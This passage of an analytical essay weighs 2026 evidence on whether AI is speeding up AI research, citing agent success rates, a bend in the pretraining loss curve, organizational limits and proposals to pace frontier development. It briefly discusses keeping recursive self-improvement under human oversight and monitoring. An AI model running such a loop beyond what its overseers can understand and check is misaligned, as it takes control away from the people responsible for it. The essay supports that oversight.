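OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. The company did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

OpenAI published more detail in November in a second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of their assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75 percent of those that involved writing code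 to run finished models.

If a project needed one task of each kind and the failures were independent, an agent would complete both about one time in five, and a person would have to step in the rest of the time. The 46 percent figure also depends on which tasks researchers chose to hand over. It will understate progress if they hand over more ambitious tasks as the agents improve, and overstate progress if they learn to avoid what the agents do badly.

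In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. An internal capability index had risen steadily, and the company attributed one model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment.

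But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI had replaced some human effort without raising the total, or if the change came after the October figures. An executive's remark is weaker evidence than a measured index, though, and this one includes no estimate of the loop gain.

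### A bend in the loss curve

Another sign of acceleration came from pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. In November OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, fitted two straight lines to these data. The logarithmic loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

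Either a self-amplifying loop or the end of a delay could produce such a bend. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, noted that OpenAI had reportedly failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years. Its president had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed the problem, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and used computing power that was already available. A few more models should help to distinguish the two explanations, because a backlog runs out, while a loop with a gain above 1 does not slow down until something changes it.

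Measures of what the finished models can do show no matching bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, describes a hypothesis that METR published on 5 December to explain the gap. Models may differ in how well they use long answers, which would affect their test scores but not their pretraining loss. For now, the steepest curve in the 2026 evidence measures only one part of research ability.

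### Human and organizational limits

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expected AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but thought the pace of its effects would depend more on how fast people and organizations change than on AI's capabilities. A hospital that gets a better diagnostic system, for example, still has to retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes.

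This does not directly answer the question about r, because an AI company can use a new model for research on the day it finishes training, without waiting for hospitals to adopt it. The loop inside the company might therefore run much faster than the effects spread outside it. Kapoor and his colleagues took automated AI research seriously but did not assume it would lead to superintelligence.

They also described a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and what it can do on open-ended ones. Research includes both. A program can check whether new code runs faster, but there is no such test for deciding which question deserves six months of computing power. If people continue to make those decisions, human effort will limit the whole process, much as a fixed number of chips does in the table above. It is uncertain whether the chasm will last. Anthropic's researchers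 told METR of "signs of life" in autonomous work on the most important parts of training.

### Attempts at damping

Eth and Davidson suggested that human reactions might hold AI progress near r = 1, with steady exponential growth. During the COVID pandemic, governments imposed restrictions when infections rose and lifted them when infections fell, so in many countries each case caused about one more for long periods. People might similarly slow AI research when it seemed too fast and encourage it when it seemed too slow. This is negative feedback, which works less well when the correction comes late. Governments had weekly case counts, but a company may use its strongest models internally for months before the public learns of them.

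OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more deliberate regulator. Each company would adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measures, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December by publishing his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could stay within the limit while its models became much better at research.

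Anthropic had already tried slowing down by itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision, and smaller research projects continued.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) uses a model to estimate that the six-week postponement delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6 percent of its length. It is plausible that the delay was so much shorter than the postponement, because a later training run can start with better methods and Anthropic's competitors were not waiting. The time could still be valuable if Anthropic used it to fix a security problem, since that benefit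 doesn't depend on delaying anyone else.

Amodei also announced an experiment that acts on the loop more directly, in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If the company finished a new model every three months, the wait would lengthen each round by about 15 percent and leave the gain unchanged. But a fixed wait matters more as the rounds get shorter. With r above 1, the formula gives rounds of a week, then a day, then an hour, while a company that kept to the rule could complete at most 26 a year.
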